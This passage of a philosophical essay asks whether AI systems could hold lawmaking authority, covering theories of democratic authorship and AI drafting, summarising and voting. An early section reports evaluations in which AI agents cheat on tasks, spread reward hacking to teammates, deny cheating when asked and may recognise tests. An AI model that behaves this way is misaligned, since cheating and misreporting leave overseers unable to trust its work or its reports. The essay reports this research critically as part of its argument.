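### Whether tests predict conduct in office

An AI system can forecast well and still misuse power. It might identify the schedule that best serves the legislature's goal but recommend another, or tamper with the figures that officials use to judge it. Citizens would therefore need evidence about how it behaves as well as how accurately it forecasts.

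Some of that evidence is now public. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a website that publishes its safety tests of AI models. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

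Differences this large make it fairly easy to rule out the worst systems, but they are less useful for deciding whether the best one is good enough. At a rate of 0.8%, a system that handled 1,000 similar tasks a year would cheat on about eight. To be 95% confident that a system cheats less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive runs without cheating, and the result would apply only to tasks like the ones they tested. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents citizens from checking how closely the items resemble setting taxes.

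Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about how a model would behave when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model that is honest about small tasks may still cheat when it has more to gain, just as an official who never steals stationery may still take a large bribe.

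Testers can also miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to search evaluation records for rule-breaking, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

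A government would probably use many AI agents together, and agents can behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Testing agents one at a time could therefore make a department of them look much safer than it is.

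The most important evidence concerns whether a system would do serious harm if it had the chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals was low as of July. It listed several limitations, including that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in all 3,000 runs and then behave differently in office.

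Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability is a poor basis for giving a system power, because only a very capable system is worth obeying, and a system's limitations protect people less as it becomes more capable.

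The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms for later reviews, after Anthropic announced better access for outside evaluators. But giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and the company said it did so to avoid helping other developers. Citizens would have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed, so they would need to know whether METR was reliable.

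Better access would not solve everything, because the methods for measuring risk are new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' tests. Viehoff's worry about marks of authority applies here too, because developers would have an even stronger reason to train for a high safety score if it gave an AI the right to set taxes.

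Politicians also behave better when they know people are watching, and they are harder to test than AI systems. But people have centuries of evidence about how politicians use power, and almost none about how an AI system would use it.

### When rival systems disagree

Viehoff notes that a citizen doesn't necessarily have reason to obey an expert just because she knows the expert judges better than she does. If she can just as easily identify someone who judges even better, she has reason to obey that person instead, and she can't obey both when they disagree. Citizens would often face this problem with several AI developers competing.

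Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of questions, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. On the other 18%, each is right half the time, so a citizen who is right 60% of the time should trust her own judgment. She would then be right about 92% of the time overall, compared with 90% if she always followed the same system. If the second system were right only 85% of the time, the first would be right in 61% of their disagreements, which is still hardly better than the citizen. These figures assume that the disputed questions are no harder for her than the rest, but they probably are. If the systems shared errors, their agreement would also be weaker evidence that they were right.

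When systems disagree about facts, officials can often wait and see which was right. Waiting wouldn't help if two systems made identical forecasts but recommended different tax schedules because one set inequality aversion (ε) at 0.2 and the other at 1. Citizens would tend to favour whichever system shared their values. Viehoff thinks that when people need to coordinate, experts usually lack authority, even over people who recognise their expertise, unless they can get enough others to follow them. On his view, if half the country followed each system, neither schedule would bind anyone.

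A legislature could settle the matter by appointing one of the systems to an office. Viehoff's objection to a duty to obey experts doesn't rule this out. If the office has authority for a reason other than expertise, such as the need for a single tax schedule, only the people making the appointment have to be able to tell which system is best. Viehoff thinks they should allow for their own mistakes in judging reliability. This is especially important for people writing a constitution, because the abilities an office requires may change over the decades their rules remain in force. Since developers replace their models every few months, a constitution that named a particular system, or even a particular test, would soon be out of date.

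Viehoff also thinks that if an office gets its authority partly from citizens deciding as equals, preserving that equality may generally matter more than making the office-holder more accurate, though he leaves the full argument for another time. If a legislature appointed the ministry's system for a year, people would owe the tax because the system held that office, and they would still owe it if the legislature had picked a somewhat worse system.

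## The argument that the governed must be authors of their laws

Estlund and Viehoff both rely on how hard it is to recognise a better decision-maker or agree on one. Even if every citizen could see that the ministry's AI system set fairer taxes than the legislature, some philosophers would object, because people would be living under taxes they had no part in setting.

### Rousseau and Kant

Rousseau thought that people who make their laws together obey only themselves. "The people, subjected to law, ought to be its author," he wrote (quoted in Lovett 2020, *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*). He thought citizens should vote on what would serve the common good, not on what would suit them personally, and that nobody could do this on another person's behalf. He also imagined a lawgiver of superior intelligence who would write the laws of a new state, but those laws would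 take force only if the people voted for them.

Immanuel Kant made self-legislation the basis of morality, and in politics he turned it into a test for lawmakers. In a 1793 essay, he argued that a law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it. One of his examples was a war tax. Subjects can't call it unjust merely because they think the war is unnecessary, but a whole people could not agree to a tax that fell on some landowners and spared others of the same rank. Kant later wrote that the power to make law belongs to the united will of the people. But a king or a computer could apply Kant's test alone, because it depends only on what people could accept, not on anything they do.

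### Habermas on private rights and public self-government

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted citizens to have a more active part. In *Between Facts and Norms*, an essay summarising his 1992 book of the same name, Habermas (1999) holds that people under law are autonomous only insofar as they can understand themselves as authors of the rules they must obey. The state demands only that you pay your taxes, whatever your motive, but Habermas thinks you should also be able to pay out of respect for the law, which requires the law to be legitimate. Modern societies have no religion or moral code that everyone accepts as a higher law, so he concludes that legitimacy has to come from the way citizens make the law.

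Liberals have usually put individual rights first, as a barrier against majorities, while republicans since Aristotle have put self-government first. Habermas argues that individual rights and self-government presuppose each other. He uses "private autonomy" for the freedom to live as you choose without having to justify yourself, and "public autonomy" for the freedom to take part in making the law.

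Self-government depends on private rights because citizens of a large society can govern themselves only through law, and law requires legal persons who hold rights. A people that voted to abolish all individual rights would therefore abolish its means of governing itself.

Private rights depend on self-government because a right to equal treatment does not specify which cases are alike. Suppose a tax code lets workers deduct the cost of driving to work but not the cost of child care. Whether this treats parents equally depends on which differences between workers matter. Habermas thinks legislators and judges can't know that until the people affected have argued publicly about what they need. Baynes (2026) notes in *Habermas's Case for Democracy* that this puts him on the side of feminist critics of the law, who object when women have too little say in defining the terms on which they live.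 A wise ruler could not just give people the correct list of rights. Gerstenberg reports in *Radical democracy and the rule of law* that Habermas calls doing so "paternalism".

Neither half of Habermas's argument proves as much as he wants. An autocrat can run a legal system that enforces contracts and protects property, so law may need some rights without needing equal or extensive ones. The philosopher Joshua Cohen made a similar objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. The point about child care is stronger, but it shows only that lawmakers must hear from citizens. A system that interviewed every parent might collect more of their views than a parliament does, so Habermas would need a further reason why parents should also decide.

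Habermas also means less by "authors" than Rousseau did. He thinks citizens could literally write their laws only in a small, homogeneous society where nearly everyone took part, if at all. In a modern state, they argue in the press, in associations and at protests, and the resulting public opinion puts pressure on parliament. He compares this to besieging a castle without trying to capture it. Baynes reads him as basing legitimacy mainly on the expectation that this process will produce reasonable laws, and less on how many citizens take part. Anyone who relied on that expectation alone would have to seriously consider rule by a machine that produced more reasonable laws. Habermas describes public opinion as "subjectless", and Gerstenberg asks who the "self" in self-legislation would then be.

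### Joint authorship

Lovett and Zuehl think the laws' authors are individual citizens who share an intention. Their argument starts from private life. Most people want to choose their partner, their career and where they live, and not only because they expect to choose well. Following Raz, they call this self-authorship and think it makes a life better in itself.

To author some part of your life, you have to cause it. If a lottery happened to assign you the career you wanted, your life would match your wishes without expressing them. You also need several options that you find acceptable and that differ in ways that matter to you. Someone who would be shot for not becoming an engineer has hardly authored their career.

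You control your choice of career, but no citizen controls the law. If authorship always required individual control, a law could have at most one author. Lovett and Zuehl reply that people can also be authors together, and they adapt an account of shared intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A group jointly intends to do something when three conditions hold:

1. Each member aims for the group to do it.
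2. Each member plans to contribute, and the plans fit together.
3. Most members are disposed to do their part only if they think enough others will do theirs for it to help.

Two housemates who decide to paint their house blue can meet all three. One plans to paint the front and back, the other plans to paint the sides, and neither would start unless the other were going to help. If they carry out the plan, they are joint authors of the blue house. Their intention must also produce the result in the normal way. If an outsider kept rearranging the world to fit whatever they intended, the housemates might not count as authors of the result.

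The political example is Social Security, the American system of public pensions. Suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters wanted to create it together and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt if enough others would. Roosevelt won, the party gained large majorities in Congress in 1934, and Social Security became law in 1935. Those voters would be its joint authors even though none of them wrote any of it. The party's actual 1932 platform, however, supported old-age insurance only under state laws. Voters' intentions are also often vaguer than the resulting laws.

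Elected representatives can therefore write the laws without depriving citizens of authorship, provided that citizens affect what the representatives do. Voters can choose candidates who share their aims, or remove representatives who depart from those aims. A popular dictator does not meet this condition, because he would keep his power if people turned against him. Lovett and Zuehl also consider a village whose elders would lose power if the villagers stopped supporting them. The villagers are authors of the elders' rule, but not of what the elders decide.

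The requirement also counts against lottocracy, in which randomly chosen citizens make the laws. The few hundred people in the chamber would be authors, but the intentions of the millions outside it would have no effect, even if those people would have voted the same way had they been as well informed. Enlightened preference voting would leave many people out for the same reason. In the bus referendum, the statisticians used only the votes of people who passed the quiz, so the 600 who failed had no effect on the result.

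Existing democracies may not do well on this test either. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed changes to American policy and found that average citizens often got what they wanted, but their preferences had almost no effect once the researchers accounted for those of the affluent and of interest groups. If that is right, American policy often matches what citizens want without their having caused it. Critics reply that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, which makes it hard to separate the influence of one group from that of the other.

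Joint authorship does not require equal votes. Lovett and Zuehl accept that people could still form joint intentions and carry them out under Mill's plural voting, and they object to his scheme on grounds of equality. So authorship counts heavily against full AI rule but hardly at all against giving graduates a second vote.

### The legislative algorithm

Lovett and Zuehl's main evidence that self-government matters in itself is an example from Zuehl's doctoral dissertation, *Collective Self-Determination* (2016). A reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. A country could amend its constitution to replace its legislature with the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl think a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to do so, but would lose something important.

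Lovett and Zuehl conclude that people ruled by the algorithm would lose their joint authorship of the laws. They would still have perfect laws, and they would still be equals, since no citizen would have any power over the laws. Joint authorship is valuable, according to Zuehl's dissertation, because people who control their institutions together can see them as extensions of their own agency and expressions of their values, and so feel at home in their society.

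Some philosophers find the example too far-fetched to judge. Lovett and Zuehl reply that it is a high-tech version of an old complaint about government by the "dead hand of the past". Lovett imagines a brilliant founder who wrote an unchangeable constitution, so detailed that it leaves citizens little to decide. They do better by following it than by deciding for themselves. Something still seems wrong with this arrangement, even though the founder is dead and rules nobody. Niko Kolodny, who explains the value of democracy in terms of equality, answers that rigid constitutions are bad only when they have bad results.

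Real cases can't easily settle this, because every old constitution becomes outdated in some way, and people may dislike it for that reason. The algorithm can't become outdated, but it is hard to believe fully in a flawless lawmaker. People have used software that failed and heard of rulers who claimed to be infallible, and some of their unease about the algorithm probably comes from that.

Familiarity may also explain some of it. Imagine a country that adopted the algorithm three hundred years ago. A reformer proposes an elected legislature, which will sometimes pass unjust laws and send innocent people to prison. Many people who would hate to give up a legislature would probably hesitate to create one, knowing this. The algorithm's subjects may still have missed something all along, but this hesitation suggests that what they missed matters less than people who already vote think.

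The intuition is more convincing when more than one option is just. A country can justly choose longer holidays or higher incomes, and larger parks or cheaper housing. If several sets of laws are perfectly just, the algorithm has to pick one, and citizens who would have picked another have lost something even though neither choice is a mistake. It is less obvious that people lose much when they can no longer vote on whether to allow torture.

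The intuition is at least widespread, since most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey rejected rule-making by AI even assuming it would be more accurate. But if an unjust society has strong reasons to adopt the algorithm, then authorship is one value among others, and the example doesn't show that a law can bind people only if they made it.

### Self-government as protection from coercion

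Many philosophers value self-government for a more defensive purpose, to stop the state from making people unfree. Anna Stilz, whom Lovett and Zuehl discuss, holds that state coercion threatens people's autonomy unless it reflects their own judgements about who should govern them and how. Philip Pettit understands freedom as not living under anyone's arbitrary power. On his view, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could become cruel at any time, and a state that its citizens do not control has the same kind of power over them.

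Thomas Simpson objected that Pettit's remedy recreates the problem, because a people that can act as a team to control the state also has dominating power over each individual. Frank Lovett and Pettit reject the charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, but members of unpopular minorities have reason to take it seriously.

Lovett and Zuehl use the legislative algorithm against these defensive views. They argue that only an agent can coerce people, and the algorithm is not an agent. If self-government served only as protection from a coercive lawmaker, people would lose nothing by letting the algorithm make their laws. Lovett and Zuehl also think self-government is good to have, as a friendship is, and not merely a way to avoid something bad.

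This argument moves too quickly, because human officials would still seize the wages of people who refused to pay their taxes, and Stilz could say that this coercion no longer reflected the judgement of the people who suffered it. James Wilson's *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy* (2021), which Lovett and Zuehl also class as defensive, supports another reply. Wilson argues that people have a claim to authority over the social setting in which they choose, because others constantly direct their choices within it. Under the algorithm, your employer and your landlord would still direct your choices, on terms that none of you had set. The example therefore doesn't show that self-government has positive value, because defensive theories can also explain the loss.

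### One vote, the losing side and 300 million people

A single vote almost never decides an election, but Lovett and Zuehl argue that something can be a partial cause of a result that would have happened without it. If a town approves a tax by 600 votes to 400, any one of the 600 could have stayed at home and the tax would still have passed. Each of them must still be a partial cause, since otherwise nobody would have caused the tax to pass.

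The 400 who voted against the tax are a bigger problem, because they did not intend it. Rousseau's notorious answer was that people who lose a vote were mistaken about the general will. Lovett and Zuehl admit that the losers have less self-government than the winners, but argue that they still have some. Parties alternate in power and seldom rewrite every law, so today's losers are often authors of much existing law. They may also share authorship of a policy's general character even if they oppose its details. People in Britain who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can all share authorship of the decision to have one. And people who lose a vote may still share authorship of their country's practice of deciding such things by voting.

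These replies help temporary losers but do little for a permanent minority, as Lovett and Zuehl accept. Also, if anyone owes the tax, the 400 owe it as much as the 600 do, so authorship of a particular law can't be what gives each person a duty to obey it. A defender of democracy must explain the losers' duty in some other way, such as by the fairness of giving everyone an equal say.

People who vote for the winning party may also disagree with each other. Suppose a party wins 60 of 100 votes. Of its voters, 25 want its tax schedule, 20 want its schools policy and 15 just dislike the other party's leader. When the party passes its tax schedule, at most 25 people are authors of it. More of the party's voters might share a broader aim, such as a stronger economy, and Lovett and Zuehl think voters can be authors of economic growth if they set out together to elect the party that would best achieve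 it. But a broader aim explains less of what the law contains.

Lovett and Zuehl accept that deep disagreement reduces self-government. They conclude that there is a case for deciding more things locally, because a country contains every disagreement found within its towns and adds others. They also say there is special reason to draw boundaries around people who tend to agree. That is harder to accept, because it could favour separating groups that have lived together for centuries. They can answer that self-government is only one of several considerations in deciding where to put a border.

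Even a united country may seem too large for each citizen to share meaningfully in authorship of its laws. In 1819 the French writer Benjamin Constant argued that an individual's influence is "lost in the multitude" of a modern state, and one vote among 300 million looks like a negligible share of authorship. Lovett and Zuehl think this objection wrongly assumes that your share of authorship is proportional to your own influence. On their account, the influence of the joint intention matters instead, and sharing an intention with millions of people usually makes it more powerful. You need only some influence of your own, just as each atom of a brick contributes to breaking a window.

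Lovett and Zuehl argue that, even if size makes no difference, you would lose something by letting the whole country vote on whom you should marry. You would often lose the vote, and even when you won, you would be an author only by luck, because the result would have been the same if you had changed your mind. This explains much of what is wrong with such a vote, but it applies to taxes too, since a voter who changes her mind about a tax cannot change the result either. Joint authorship of the law is therefore a weaker kind of autonomy than people have over their own lives.

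This reply also does not address a difficulty with large groups. The housemates know each other's plans and each waits for the other, but many voters would turn out whatever anyone else did, because they think voting is a duty or want to express support for a hopeless candidate. Most accounts of joint intention also require everyone involved to know that the others share it. Lovett and Zuehl call this requirement too demanding for large groups and mention that philosophers might weaken it, but they don't say how. Without an answer, it is hard to tell a nation with a joint intention from millions of people who happen to want the same thing.

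### Voters who do not know what they are choosing

In 1954 most Americans could not name a single branch of the US government. Lovett argues that ignorance like this damages democracy even if it doesn't harm policy. If a graduate chooses between banking and philosophy knowing only that one involves money and the other involves books, the choice is free, but it hardly expresses what the graduate values. A voter who doesn't know what the candidates would do is in the same position.

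The mistakes matter because knowledge changes votes. Bartels found a ten-point gap between actual and fully informed votes. Lovett points out that random voting would have doubled that gap, so by this measure actual voters were only halfway from random choice to informed choice.

Voters could learn more if they wanted to, so perhaps they have chosen their ignorance. Lovett replies with the example of another graduate, who has studied both careers carefully but takes a pill that erases the knowledge just before deciding. The graduate freely chose to take the pill, but the career decision still poorly expresses the graduate's values.

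Voters' opinions must also be their own. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. About 70% of the public supported the idea before the first debate. Gabriel Lenz found that afterwards, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who had learned his position adopted it, while Bush supporters who had opposed the idea became much more likely to favour it. In a field experiment, David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded state legislators to write to constituents who disagreed with them. The letters changed some constituents' minds, and letters with more arguments worked no better than letters that simply stated the legislator's position. If voters get their opinions from politicians, a policy based on those opinions expresses the politicians' will more than the voters'.

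Lovett thinks this impairs autonomy most when people twist the evidence to agree with their party, but also when they sensibly use the party as a shortcut, because a party can easily be wrong. The second claim seems too strict. In Lupia's study, some Californians voted against whatever the insurance industry supported, and they had good reason to expect the industry to favour its own profits. People rely on others for most of what they know, and a career choice can be your own even if you took a teacher's advice.

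Lovett concludes that handing decisions to an expert body such as the Federal Reserve does not give citizens back their authorship, since interest rates then express the Federal Reserve's will. Lovett also concludes that citizens who have little authorship to begin with lose less of it by handing over power. The argument against AI rule is therefore weakest in the countries whose voters know least.

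Democracy still has some value where voters are ignorant. Lovett and Zuehl think a state may owe its citizens democracy, just as parents may owe their adult children the freedom to make their own decisions even if the children use it badly. Ignorant voters can also learn, whereas under the legislative algorithm nothing they learned would affect the law.

### Whether electing representatives is enough

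Rousseau said the English were free only while they were electing members of parliament, and slaves as soon as the election was over. Reiter takes a similar view in *The Authorship Principle* (2026), which defines democracy as collective authorship, meaning that the people who live under laws share in making them. Reiter argues that representation separates citizens from that power even when they elect their representatives. On this view, citizens of most self-described democracies are ruled by other people's decisions.

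Lovett and Zuehl's account leads to a more plausible conclusion. A person who hires an architect and rejects two designs before accepting the third has a real part in shaping the house. Whether voters have a comparable part in their laws depends on how much elections change what representatives do, which varies between countries and issues. Reiter's complaint is justified where elections change little, but that is a fault of those elections, not of representation itself.

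Reiter argues that the right to make law comes from sharing in its consequences, and that people whom a law does not affect must not have binding authority over it. This fits the common complaint about politicians who cut services they never use. The rule would also exclude an AI system from setting income tax, however accurate its forecasts, because the system pays no tax and can't lose its job.

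As a general rule, though, it is too strong. Courts use judges who have no stake in a case, because people with something to gain are tempted to favour themselves. A childless legislator may divide money between schools more fairly than a parent whose child attends one of them. The rule also depends on deciding whom a law affects, and people disagree about that as much as they do about taxes. American vehicle standards affect people abroad through the climate, so if everyone affected had a right to take part, American voters would have to share the decision with most of the world.

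## Whether people remain authors of laws that AI drafts or decides

Under the legislative algorithm, citizens have no influence on the law. Governments that use AI in law-making mostly intend people to still vote, comment or give instructions at some point. Lovett and Zuehl count those people as joint authors of a law if their shared intentions help to cause it. A rough test is whether the law would have been different if enough people had wanted something else.

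### Laws that AI drafts and legislators pass

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the city from charging people to replace stolen water meters. According to the Associated Press, he submitted the text unchanged, and the other 35 councillors passed it without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário and his colleagues are still plausible authors of the law, much like someone who has a lawyer draft a will. Rosário knew what he wanted the law to do, the text did it, and his colleagues could see what they were voting for.

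Suppose legislators ask the finance ministry's AI system for a tax bill that reduces poverty without losing revenue. The system also has to make many other choices, such as how to treat rent, child care and second jobs. If no legislator looks at those provisions, the law's treatment of child care reflects nobody's view, unless the people who trained the system had one.

A final yes-or-no vote leaves a lot of power to whoever writes the proposal, as the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose the top tax rate is 30%, the legislator in the middle wants 40%, and every legislator votes for whichever rate is closer to the one they want. A bill that sets the rate at 49% will pass, because 49 is closer to 40 than 30 is. If legislators can amend the bill, they will bring the rate down to 40%. So they need the power to change an AI system's draft and must understand it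 well enough to know what to change.

Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) mentions a US congressman who finds the AI model Claude invaluable for outlining bills. A legislator can easily rewrite an outline, but the outline may influence which options he considers.

The United Arab Emirates has a much more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help write laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make law-making up to 70% faster. The system still seems unfinished, since in November 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was developing a system for "legislative intelligence", according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

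The following month, the government issued a decree-law on federal entities' use of AI, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026). The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that humans must review AI's decisions and recommendations, and that AI systems may not take over government authorities' decision-making powers. If these rules cover law-making too, AI can draft federal laws but not decide them.

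That would protect officials' authorship more than citizens'. The country's Federal National Council only advises on laws, and citizens chosen by the authorities elect just half of its members. Citizens therefore have little authorship to lose to AI, but faster law-making could still leave them less time to notice a bill and object to it.

### Laws that start from an AI summary of what people want

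AI could also give citizens more influence by combining what thousands of them say. The best-known attempt is DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

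The members' opinions clearly influenced these statements, but the system chose the winner by counting votes that the model had predicted, not votes that anyone had cast. If the members then approve the winning statement, their role is like that of a client who accepts an architect's design. They have only supplied data if a government makes the statement law without asking them.

The designers also influence the result, because they choose the voting rule. Suppose seven people rank three statements. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. Statement A has the most first places, but B would beat A by four votes to three and C by five to two. Which statement counts as the group's view therefore depends on the rule. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, make a similar point about all such methods, including opinion polls. They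 argue that a public has no single will to discover, so people should treat the results as a compass and keep questioning them.

Later systems have earned high ratings from the people whose views they describe. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) discusses one called Generative Social Choice, in which GPT-4 wrote a short list of statements to represent a larger group. 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

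Lazar and Manuali are not convinced that such results would carry over to politics. People may like a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreements, and they compromise more readily in an experiment than when they have something to lose. Nobody can check how a language model arrived at a statement, or be sure that no one manipulated it, whereas someone who loses an ordinary vote can check the count. These are good reasons not to let the statements settle anything, but they are weaker objections to a legislature that uses the statements as suggestions and then votes.

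Summaries of public comments seem safer, and Lazar and Manuali think they could help governments listen to more people. They mainly worry that language models summarise common points well but miss unusual ones. If 12 of 10,000 responses come from dialysis patients who could die in a planned power cut, a summary that leaves them out is worse than useless. Much of their evidence comes from models that are now old. Tired officials miss things too, but they make different mistakes from one another, while a single model that reads every consultation could leave out the same kind of comment each time.

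### Laws that AI delegates vote on

A more radical proposal would give every citizen an AI delegate that learns what they want and votes on every bill for them. If it worked, your wishes would affect the law through the delegate, much as they would through a friend you had authorized to vote for you.

In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew (2026) had a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates vote on ten real shareholder proposals. About a week later, each student spent a class session teaching an AI agent how they make such decisions. The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on the same proposals and matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

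Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. One student had asked for the questions her agent expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his agent to argue with him. Hall and colleagues calculated that coin tosses would produce two perfect scores about 1 time in 4,600. But the agents did better than coin tosses overall, and if all thirty had the same 62% chance of matching on each vote, at least two would get perfect scores about 3% of the time. The two students' methods may well have helped, but a larger test would have to confirm it.

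Even delegates this poor could produce the right result in a large country if their mistakes were random. Suppose 60% of citizens support a bill and every delegate has a 62% chance of voting as its citizen would. About 52% of the delegates will vote for the bill, so it passes. Now suppose the delegates share a bias against the bill. Supporters' delegates vote correctly 55% of the time and opponents' delegates 72.5% of the time, which still averages 62%. Only 44% of the delegates now vote for the bill, so it fails because of a bias in the model that no citizen intended.

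Hall and colleagues then put the agents in a simulated legislature, where each had 100 tokens for buying and selling votes on three divisive proposals. The students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents bought votes that were already on their side. One did sell its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spend the tokens on the other two, though that may have been luck.

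In an earlier experiment, Hall let agents with conflicting goals write their own constitution. Over twelve sessions it grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents spent nearly all their debates on procedure. Hall has also found that agents with repetitive, grinding work were more likely to start talking like aggrieved Marxists. In Hall's work on shareholder proposals, small changes in wording could reverse an agent's recommendation, so delegating votes to such an agent gives power to whoever words the bill.

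These were small experiments with imaginary stakes, and the class used a model far from the best available. Better agents would probably avoid many of the mistakes, but they would not change who owns the delegates. The company that runs them can alter millions of votes with one update, and Hall asks what a delegate would do if told to file a complaint against the company that built it.

Lazar and Manuali object even to AI delegates that work well, though they accept that such delegates might be more faithful than politicians. A delegate that learns from your past answers treats your opinions as settled, when democratic politics is supposed to give you chances to change them by meeting people who disagree. Even if it kept asking for your latest opinion, you would still miss those meetings. Politics also produces new proposals that nobody could have found by combining the opinions people already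 held.

They add that people on the losing side would have little reason to accept the result. This objection is weaker, since officials could count the delegates' votes, and everyone understands a majority. The losers would have a reasonable complaint only if they suspected that the delegates had voted wrongly.

The objection about settled opinions bears on authorship. If your delegate votes on a fisheries bill you have never heard of, it may vote as you would have wanted, but you had no intention for it to carry out. The Stanford students, too, often did not know what they thought. An agent sometimes put a principle into words that felt right to them, but at other times they felt they were letting it think for them. A delegate that explained the main bills and asked for instructions would leave citizens with more authorship but save them less time.

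### Laws that AI decides under a mandate

In the last arrangement, an AI system makes the laws and citizens vote from time to time on whether to keep it. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines such a system, called Landru. It follows public opinion closely, and most people agree that its policies are far better than politicians'. Politicians begin to copy its proposals, and eventually a referendum gives Landru the power to make policy itself.

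The citizens who voted for this, like villagers who can remove their elders, are authors of Landru's mandate but not of its laws. Slater compares them to an employer who tells an assistant to make important decisions. The employer didn't make those decisions, even though the assistant did nothing wrong by making them and the employer might have decided the same way. Slater doesn't say how often citizens would have to renew the mandate. A vote every fifty years seems too rare, because on Slater's view a people governs itself only if it keeps making important decisions over time.

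Elected politicians also make laws that voters never asked for, but they usually want to be re-elected, so they try to guess what voters will punish. An AI system will do this only if someone has designed it to, or if its developer wants to keep the contract. Elections also let voters choose between programmes, whereas a vote on whether to keep Landru covers thousands of laws at once and offers no alternative.

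A country could fix part of this by letting voters choose between mandates. One party might promise to set the system's aversion to inequality (ε) at 0.2 and another at 1. The winning side would then share authorship of how far the tax system redistributes income, but not of how it treats child care. This assumes that citizens could withdraw the mandate, which may be difficult once a government depends on the system.

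### Whether opaque decisions shut citizens out

People can correct a draft, instruct a delegate or withdraw a mandate sensibly only if they have some idea of what the AI system is doing. The legal philosopher John Danaher thinks they increasingly won't. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, models his argument on Estlund's worry about rule by experts:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
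2. The more governments rely on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is space. This is efficient, but workers can no longer find anything without the software's directions. Governments could end up in the same position through a series of sensible steps. Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to identify tax evaders, even if they know it catches them more often than officials do.

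Danaher doubts that human reviewers would solve the problem, because either nobody could follow the system or only a few experts could, and the public would have to trust those experts. Giving everyone a personal AI adviser would leave people dependent on whoever designed it. He points out that the people who did best playing alongside chess programs were those who deferred to them. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. But Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms, which may be more accurate than officials and sometimes less biased. He thinks people may have to accept understanding less in return.

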